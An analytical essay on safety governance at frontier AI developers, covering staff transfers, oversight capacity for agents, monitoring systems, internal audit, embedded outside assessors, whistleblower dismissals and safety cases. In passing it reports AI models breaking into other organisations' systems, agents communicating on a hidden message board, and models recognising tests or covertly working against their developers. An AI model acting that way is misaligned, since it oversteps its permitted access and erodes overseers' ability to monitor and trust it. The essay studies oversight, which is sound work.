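*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with about two dozen people, who struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches and to show results to managers who wanted numbers. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from colleagues whose knowledge and trust they needed. Those who raised problems took personal risks, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

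Interviews like these show how the work felt to participants, but not how common their experiences were. The participants mostly worked on fairness, privacy and similar concerns rather than catastrophic risks. Frontier developers have since created safety departments with budgets and published duties. Comparable interviews with their safety staff from 2025 or 2026 appear scarce, so it is hard to know how much has improved, though reorganisations remain frequent at OpenAI at least.

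The findings also show that when a community of practice relies on volunteers, it covers only what interests them. Its engineers may discuss cyberattacks, for example, while nobody studies lonely users. Volunteers may also stop coming when they learn that promotion depends on shipping products. A manager can address both problems by counting safety work in performance reviews and assigning someone to the subjects nobody has chosen.

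### Moving 150 engineers

In early April 2026 Anthropic began temporarily moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic described the transfer in August, in the same post that discussed its models' break-ins at other organisations. The transfer began about three months before Anthropic recognised those break-ins, so it wasn't a response to them.

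Anthropic credits its security team with prompting the transfer of staff. The team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, because staff were using far more AI agents than the existing controls could handle and the Mythos model was powerful enough to attract well-resourced hackers. The team directed a company-wide effort that took priority over research where necessary. On this account, a standing group with authority moved people before an accident forced the company to act. But the account is Anthropic's own, and the company had reason to emphasise its foresight just after disclosing the break-ins. The arrival of a new model also helped prompt the transfer.

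Product engineers can be useful quickly in this kind of work because they know which of their services still use an old configuration and which accounts no longer need access to customers' data. Anthropic's staff removed some of that access, blocked outgoing network traffic by default and retired shared internal services. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. Such criteria are better than a fixed end date, which would let a team leave with the work unfinished.

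But newcomers also take up the specialists' time. If each of 150 arrivals needed two hours of help a week, the specialists would spend 300 hours a week on it, the full-time work of seven or eight people. The newcomers wouldn't know which earlier tests had given misleading results, and by the time they learned, many would be about to leave. The permanent staff would then have more controls to maintain, without help from the people who built them.

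The extra staff also worked mainly on dangers Anthropic had already identified. The company acknowledges that the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testing firms, and its models' break-ins happened in one such firm's test environment. A company can fix known weaknesses much faster with 150 more people, but someone still has to look for the weaknesses it hasn't identified.

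Anthropic moved more people to security and monitoring in the autumn. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the delay had made the reassignment possible and that no incident had prompted it. Staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many were serious.

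According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*, Anthropic had moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment, and Amodei announced that more than 100 others would follow. As with the April freeze, Anthropic staffed safety work by slowing other work. OpenAI did the same after the Hugging Face break-in, but Anthropic's two transfers suggest that a company can do this without waiting for an accident. The transfers don't show that either company will keep the extra staff on safety work once training returns to its usual pace.

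### How many people work on safety?

A transfer of 150 people is difficult to judge without knowing how many were already doing the work. No frontier developer appears to publish a regular count of its safety staff. Perhaps the best-known figure came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who told Fortune in August 2024 that the company's staff working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His estimate covered only people concerned with the long-term dangers of AGI, and it is now more than two years old.

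Any total for safety staff would depend heavily on whom the company counted. For example, a developer with 40 alignment researchers, 60 people who test models, 200 security engineers and 300 people who deal with misuse by customers could truthfully say that it has 40 safety staff or 600. A count based on job titles would also leave out the volunteers Rakova and colleagues interviewed. A better count would record how much time people spent on each kind of safety work and separate permanent staff from those on loan.

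Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its computing power that goes to safety. In one week in July 2026, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the part used by AI-driven research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers these estimates conservative. Anthropic also warns that computing power is an imperfect measure, because some safety research depends more on people. A clinician who reads difficult conversations, for example, may do essential work with almost no computing power. A single week of data also can't show whether the share is rising.

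### When AI leads the research

Even a careful headcount of staff would leave out AI systems, which do much of the work. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude leads when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either leads or collaborates closely with people. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude was fully autonomous.

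Most of the increase was recent. Anthropic's Michael Sellitto put the share at 3 per cent in March, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026).

Anthropic calls the index a prototype and built it from Slack messages and other internal records. The company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI work carries risks, Business Today reports. The figure doesn't mean that Claude has replaced 26 per cent of the researchers, who may have used the time they saved to start more projects. That would give the company more results to check. "Supervises" could mean reading every line of code or only glancing at the final score.

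According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose an engineer used to spend eight days writing a program and a colleague spent two days checking it. If Claude makes the writing ten times faster, the job takes 2.8 days instead of ten, and checking takes up about 70 per cent of that time. A manager who wants to speed up the job further will look for ways to shorten the checking.

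A developer therefore has to assess staffing as regularly as it assesses its models. The ten reviewers in the invented company could fall behind even with no extra launches, because each researcher would give them more to examine. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews and may be far too high. But even if researchers produced only three times as much, reviewers working one and a half times as fast would need twice as many hours to examine it all.

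### A threshold for replacing researchers

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic considers one of its capability thresholds met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Anthropic also considers it met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate Anthropic has seen without such help. Automated research must plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

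Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. To double that rate, the company would have to achieve an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity is a different test because it doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

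*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the US financial regulator on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It said separately that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to replacing all its researchers.

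Outside evidence suggests that the decision was close. According to The Indian Express, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

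Other outsiders can't easily check these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help other developers go faster.

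Once its models reach the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, including threats from employees and AI systems. It also warns that AI may by then do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and may be able to manipulate the evidence. The company will therefore need people who can check that research without relying on the same models.

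The threshold doesn't determine how many such people there should be. A company could run out of competent reviewers long before its models could replace every researcher. To guard against this, it could set a separate limit for oversight. For example, it might slow its research if employees had fully read less than a chosen share of the AI-written changes to its training code.

### How many agents can one person oversee?

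Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Software checked every action before an agent could carry it out. It blocked roughly 21,000 of the more than one billion decisions Anthropic analysed that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system checked the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 of them a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person.

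Anthropic has therefore disclosed the number of agents and the number of urgent cases, but no developer appears to publish how many agents each of its overseers is responsible for. The answer depends on how much human attention each agent receives:

**Agents per person = hours one person has each week / hours of human attention per agent each week**

Suppose a case takes two hours and each overseer has 30 hours a week. Anthropic's 50 cases would take 100 hours, or 0.0033 hours for each of the 30,000 agents, so one overseer could cover 9,000 agents. An overseer who had to spend two and a half hours a week reading each agent's work could cover only 12.

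The figure of 9,000 understates the human attention at Anthropic, because the employees who give agents their tasks also supervise them. But it would be a poor target for any company, since it includes only the cases that software escalates. To find a meaningful limit, a developer could give volunteers five, 20 or 50 agents to oversee, plant mistakes in the agents' work, and see how many agents a person can oversee before starting to miss them. The limit would probably be lower for research into new training methods than for routine code repairs.

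People also have to check whether the software is escalating the right cases. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the records it ignores contains something serious. A person who reads 50 ignored records at random has about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a serious one. For a 95 per cent chance, people would have to read about 30,000. At ten minutes each, that would take 5,000 hours, or 167 person-weeks at 30 hours a week. The ten reviewers would have time for this only in a year with seven launches or fewer.

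## Can a safety group inside a company judge that company?

The ten reviewers in the invented company are paid by the business whose models they judge. They may own shares that will rise if the next launch goes well, and they may eat lunch with the engineer whose work they want to delay. An outsider has fewer of these ties but also knows less. She won't know that last spring's reassuring score came from a broken tool, or whom to ask about it.

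It is hard to choose between insiders and outsiders because insiders may find more problems but report a smaller share of them. Suppose, using invented figures, that insiders find 80 per cent of serious problems but, under pressure, report only 40 per cent of those to anyone who could force a change, or 32 per cent of the total. Outsiders find only 30 per cent but report 95 per cent of those, or about 29 per cent of the total. People with most of an insider's access and most of an outsider's independence might find 60 per cent and report 90 per cent of those, or 54 per cent of the total. Internal auditors and embedded assessors are two attempts to combine access with independence in this way.

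In a launch review, the pressure comes all at once, when customers are waiting and the reviewers want more time, and management can quickly overrule them. A standing group is more likely to lose its independence gradually, as its budget shrinks, its best tester joins a product team, and its members learn which objections annoy the people who decide their promotions. NASA's safety staff still attended meetings when they had little means of challenging the shuttle programme that funded them.

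OpenAI's Superalignment team also kept its name while short of resources. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, co-leader Jan Leike said the team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20 per cent of the company's computing power. When OpenAI closed the team after both leaders resigned, it said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". OpenAI may have sincerely wanted to spread the team's knowledge, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a team has been integrated or merely absorbed.

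### Three lines

The Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model (2020) describes a common way to divide responsibility for risk. Management runs the first two lines, and internal auditors, who form the third, answer to the board.

| Line | Task | Who might do it at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| First | Do the work and control its risks from day to day | Engineers who train models and connect them to tools |
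| Second | Supply expertise, monitor the engineers and challenge them | Safety teams and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| Third | Check whether everyone else is managing risk properly | Internal auditors |

A community of practice brings together engineers and safety staff and can make both better at their jobs, but it has no duty to check either. In a launch review, staff supply the evidence, a body such as the Safety Advisory Group challenges it, and an executive decides. All of these people answer to management, so even a strict launch review isn't an audit.

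An auditor's independence matters when the safety community and the launch reviewers share a mistake. Suppose the community recommends a test that new models can recognise as a test, and the reviewers adopt it. They may follow every step of the procedure and still get a misleading score. An auditor can ask how anyone knows the test works, and she has no reason to defend it because she didn't design it and won't be judged by the launch. A board committee could ask the same question, but without its own auditors it depends on management for the answer.

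### What internal auditors would do

Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024) that auditors could identify ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warned that audits slow work down and that senior managers can capture the auditors.

Schuett mainly explained why a developer should have internal auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how a developer could set them up. A chief audit executive would report directly to the board, which would approve the audit plan. The auditors would work separately from the product and safety teams. A safety researcher who became an auditor would have to wait before auditing controls she had helped design.

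Auditors could check whether tests of a model's dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour. They could examine the systems around the model to see whether monitoring raises useful alerts and whether responders can contain an incident. They could also examine the company's governance to see whether the right people make decisions with the right information. Governance audits cost the least, and their findings stay valid the longest because companies seldom change who decides what. Model audits cost the most, require scarce specialists and go out of date fastest.

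A company might be tempted to buy only the cheapest kind of audit. Gomez and colleagues illustrate the danger with the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company. Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies, but attackers exploited known weaknesses it had not repaired. At OpenAI in June 2026, governance auditors might have found sensible written rules for escalating warnings. To learn whether the rules worked, they would have had to pick a real alert, such as the one about the agents' message board, and trace who heard about it.

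The proposal's baseline is an annual audit of high-risk areas. A developer could audit its riskiest areas every three or six months, particularly after a serious incident. It could also order a rapid review of an unexpected problem, lasting six to eight weeks. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of one major model release about every 110 days, so even a rapid review could last half the time between releases. Automated checks could run continuously, but someone would then have to audit them.

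Much of the work of an audit falls on the people being audited, who have to give interviews, find documents and prove they have fixed earlier problems. Too many audits lead to what Schuett calls "assurance fatigue". Answering auditors' questions also takes time away from a safety team's own tests. Giving more people access to sensitive material also gives a thief more people to target. To limit this risk, Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent audit chief inside the company who hires outside specialists for particular jobs. Only the internal auditors would then need to see the most sensitive material.

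Most of the evidence in both papers comes from banking and other industries where internal audit is standard, and neither paper shows that internal audit has made an AI developer safer. Its value would also depend on whether the board has the power to defy a popular chief executive, which an accurate audit report can't provide. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned after 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign, as Transformer recounts.

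### Anthropic's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access to internal material. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on every frontier developer to give these assessors "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment during and after training. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Altman replied that it was "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

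The two companies then had to agree on terms with the assessors. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that both had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic later became more open. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly and disclose any limits on their access.

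Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customers' data, legally privileged information and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when a question requires them.

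Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two agreed on in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This is useful because readers can at least learn when METR thinks Anthropic has hidden too much.

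These terms come close to the pledge, but so far they apply only to METR, the one organisation in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Organisations in the middle tier will receive less information but may publish without permission. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

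Anthropic says an evaluator should have no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers have given it free use of their models, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. The six assessors keep their work from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. But Anthropic chose its own assessor, and because the arrangement is voluntary, the company could in principle end it after an unwelcome report.

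Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares the scheme to regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams and have decades of experience with the process.

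A team of six can't read everything, but it can take samples. If staff had skipped a required safety step in one decision out of 20, assessors who checked 60 decisions at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case. If staff had skipped it in one out of 1,000, the chance would be only about 6 per cent. A small team is much better at finding frequent lapses than a single disastrous one. To find that one, the assessors will probably need an employee to tell them where to look.

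By November, Amodei reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the work had begun. He also proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to remove them.

### Outside reviews of Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports show why a company might want an outsider to see more than the public does. Amodei concedes in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) singles out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Even a report hundreds of pages long can therefore omit the most important fact.

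METR had reviewed several Risk Reports before it received its new access. For the August report, it read both the public and private versions, examined other internal data and interviewed staff. It concluded that the public version understated how much Anthropic's development had accelerated, which someone with only that version could not have discovered.

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that this review was separate from the embedded assessors. Even so, the review is the best evidence so far that deep access can help an outside group contradict a developer. METR criticised Anthropic, which had given it access, and Anthropic allowed the criticism to be published but removed much of the supporting detail.

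The biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous Risk Report and is now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. It is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic must approve whatever it publishes. Some caution is reasonable, since a detailed account of a gap in biological safeguards could help an attacker. But if Anthropic approves a favourable review, readers can't know whether it would have approved a damning one. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

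### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI had already let outsiders test its models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company said it had given METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs early versions of its o3 model as well as the versions it might release. This access didn't let them observe how the company worked.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people, Transluce studies how to evaluate AI, and Goodfire tries to interpret what happens inside a model. The table draws on the terms that thezvi quotes.

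| Organisation | What it will assess | Length | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether the company would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, from which OpenAI may remove confidential information |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed | A first phase covering that one run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
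| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | A continuing collaboration | Some of its findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The organisations can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what they are assessing. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying. OpenAI also hopes to agree with METR on a broader assessment of its monitoring.

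Apollo's agreement has the most detailed rules about staff. OpenAI selects the employees the assessors can speak to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Suppose an approved employee tells Apollo that a team skipped a test. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but it may remove the evidence behind a conclusion. Readers then have to decide how far they trust Apollo.

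Critics say this falls well short of an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Slack is where an employee would find doubts that colleagues left out of an official document. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms the article quotes support its description.

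A more serious limitation is that none of the four assessments is meant to check whether a company follows its own safety practices, which is the job Amodei put first. Three are mainly about models or the tests and monitors applied to them. Goodfire's work is closer to technical help, and thezvi compares it to contract work. Transluce's second assessment may come closest to checking a company's practices, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results influence release decisions.

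OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokeswoman, Gaby Raila, also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors would have deep access to the tools and models most relevant to important safety claims.

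A first phase doesn't have to deliver everything, and the agreements give outsiders evidence they didn't have before. But OpenAI presented them as support for its commitments under a voluntary White House accord, and thezvi notes that it did not mention Altman's pledge to do "the same" as Anthropic. OpenAI hasn't yet fulfilled that pledge, because Anthropic's assessors can approach staff much more freely and have a broader remit. Committing to a date for wider access, including to Slack and to the people who run its launch reviews, would make the pledge easier to believe.

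### When staff speak up

Auditors and assessors rely on what employees tell them. Amy Edmondson's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) examined why people speak up more readily in some teams than in others. She defined psychological safety as a shared belief that team members can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a plan, without suffering for it. In a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, those with more psychological safety did more to learn, for instance by asking for feedback and discussing errors. Teams that did more to learn also performed better.

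The study measured associations at one company, so it can't prove that psychological safety caused the learning. Learning well may also lead team members to trust one another. But the finding gives a developer reason to be suspicious of silence. If a safety community has raised no objections for six months, its members may have found nothing wrong, or they may be afraid to object because the last person who did was treated badly.

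Companies say they have formal channels for people who don't feel safe speaking openly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets employees report possible violations through the company's policy on raising concerns. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the complaint was about the officer in charge of the policy. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for employees who manage the most serious risks. It also protects those employees if they take certain concerns to state or federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act, but not if they take them to an outside evaluator such as METR.

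A company can have a channel that people don't trust. OpenAI tested people's trust in autumn 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. He said the company told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had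 spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators.

OpenAI disputed their account. Its research leaders said an investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, said it was still committed to outside assessors, and declined to give details because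 it generally keeps employment matters private.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company may have to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even if their safety work is excellent, and it may have good reasons not to publish the evidence. But the rules on what a researcher may tell an evaluator must be clear enough to follow. If Korbak's account is accurate, he didn't know which conversation broke the rules, and colleagues who now have to talk to assessors can't learn from his mistake.

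OpenAI could reassure its staff without making the evidence public. Its board could ask someone who doesn't report to management to examine the files and say whether the dismissals were justified. The kind of internal auditor Schuett proposed would be well suited to this, if staff believed the auditor was independent. They have some reason to doubt it, because the investigation that followed the board's attempt to remove Altman gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew, according to a *Washington Post* report that Transformer relays.

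Until somebody examines the files, OpenAI's employees have to decide for themselves how much they can safely say. An engineer with doubts about a launch can approach Apollo's assessors, but unless OpenAI has approved her in advance, the assessors must involve the company before she can tell them anything substantive.

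## How can standing and triggered review be combined?

An engineer's doubt about a launch helps only if somebody writes it down and somebody else has to answer it. A standing group is better at recording doubts, and a triggered review is better at getting them answered. In a combined system, the standing group maintains threat models, which describe step by step how a model could cause harm, along with tests for each step and a list of unanswered questions. When a review is triggered, a named person must use this knowledge to make a decision by a set date.

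Members of the standing group need the right to start a review themselves, or their warnings may never lead to more than discussion. Whoever makes the decision shouldn't be able to close a review until the group has recorded the finding, the reasons for the decision and any new questions.

OpenAI went through a cycle like this in July 2026, with the model that failed in unexpected ways on long tasks. It paused access, wrote new tests, began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions, and gave users more control over the model. It restored limited access only after these steps.

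Written policies can be vague about who decides. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes Google DeepMind's rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, the response plan goes to "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" three councils, whose names are joined by "and/or". A tester who raises the alarm can't tell from that rule which council has to respond.

### What a safety case contains

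The standing group and the reviewers can share one record if they both work from a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. The arguments also rest on assumptions, which are worth listing separately. The table applies these terms to the hypothetical model that failed the harder intrusion tests in March.

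| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States something about the system that is either true or false | The model can't carry out an intrusion from start to finish |
| Argument | Explains why the evidence supports the claim | An intrusion takes five steps, so a model that can't do the fourth can't finish |
| Evidence | Supplies the facts | The model failed the fourth step in all 200 attempts |
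| Assumptions | State the conditions under which the argument holds | Users have the same tools and computing power as the testers |

The engineers' changes in May broke the assumption, so the March results no longer supported the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as covering deployment "in a given context", and the engineers had changed the context. If they had been required to check the list of assumptions before connecting the tools, they would have learned that the model needed another test.

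In its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argues that the model can't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It reasons that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people and understand its own situation well enough to do this. Tests suggest that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.

Six outside reviewers examined this reasoning in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) and doubted that severe harm requires much stealth. In 2012 a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither accident required stealth. A model with access to an important system might do similar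 damage even if it were bad at deception, so accurate tests of its stealth wouldn't be enough to determine whether it was safe.

The reviewers also couldn't tell which tools the claim covered, who at Google would use the model, or whether the company had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy. A standing group can't watch for a change in tools unless the record lists the tools the model had.

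Their review took about four person-months, spread over three months. At the recent pace of releases, an equally thorough review of each major model would barely end before the next model was released. Reviewers could save time by concentrating on what has changed, but only if somebody has kept the previous case up to date.

### Reopening a safety case

According to Lee and colleagues, a safety case in traditional engineering remains largely fixed until the next design change or certification. An AI model's risks can change between those points, so a dynamic safety case stays connected to monitoring, and somebody has to reopen it when an assumption fails.

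*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Kelly, 2026) cites the safety standard UL 4600, under which an argument is valid only if evidence supports every claim and the evidence itself is sound. A safety case can therefore fail if new tools leave a claim without support. It can also fail if testers discover that the model recognised a test, which makes the evidence unsound even if nobody has changed how they use the model.

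Lee and colleagues propose linking claims to live measurements. For the intrusion case, the standing group might keep a list of the tools each model can use and assign one person to check it. When a new tool appears, that person marks the assumption as failed and identifies every claim that relied on it. The decider then has, say, five working days to remove the tool, obtain new test results or accept the risk in writing. The group publishes a new version of the case and keeps the old one, so later reviewers can see what changed and why.

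*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets a stricter standard for automated vehicles, which it says should never operate with an invalid safety argument after deployment. Evidence from the road is the main reason to revise the argument, but new laws, standards and incidents can also require it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes an automotive system called SMIRK, which combines a safety case with a monitor for conditions unlike those in its training data. An AI developer would need narrower warning signs, because people routinely ask chatbots unfamiliar questions. This research shows how engineers can connect monitoring to a safety case, but it is weaker evidence that doing so prevents accidents.

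Monitoring also can't check an assumption that nobody wrote down. If OpenAI had written in a safety case that its agents couldn't communicate, the first person to see the agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in would have known that the case had failed.

### OpenAI's proposal for training

Under OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026, a safety case for a frontier reinforcement learning run should describe how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article in the Chinese financial press, another member of staff looks for weaknesses in the case, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

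OpenAI holds a senior leader responsible for both the safety case and the response to any incident, and considers this in performance reviews. If staff find a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they must begin a plan to pause every affected run. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that nobody designed. Nobody can yet determine a model's intentions from its code the way an aircraft engineer can calculate the load on a part from its specifications.

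David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI after more than three years, is more critical. He argues that OpenAI mostly fixes problems after they emerge, and that AI developers work with far less redundancy and rigour than those industries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. OpenAI's explanation answers only part of this criticism, because although complexity may weaken a safety argument, that is a reason to have more backup safeguards.

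thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the guidelines far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would make a sufficiently advanced AI safe. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, because the three in OpenAI's proposal belong to one level of management. And he would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This would produce many more incidents to review, but it makes sense, because a blocked attempt still reveals what the model was trying to do.

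The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express notes. OpenAI reviews those stages separately. In November it also tied safety cases to the software that runs its research. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must link to an approved safety case. The job needs permission from a system called Control Room each time it requests output from a model. If a monitoring system triggers a shutdown of the job, the output stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every request.

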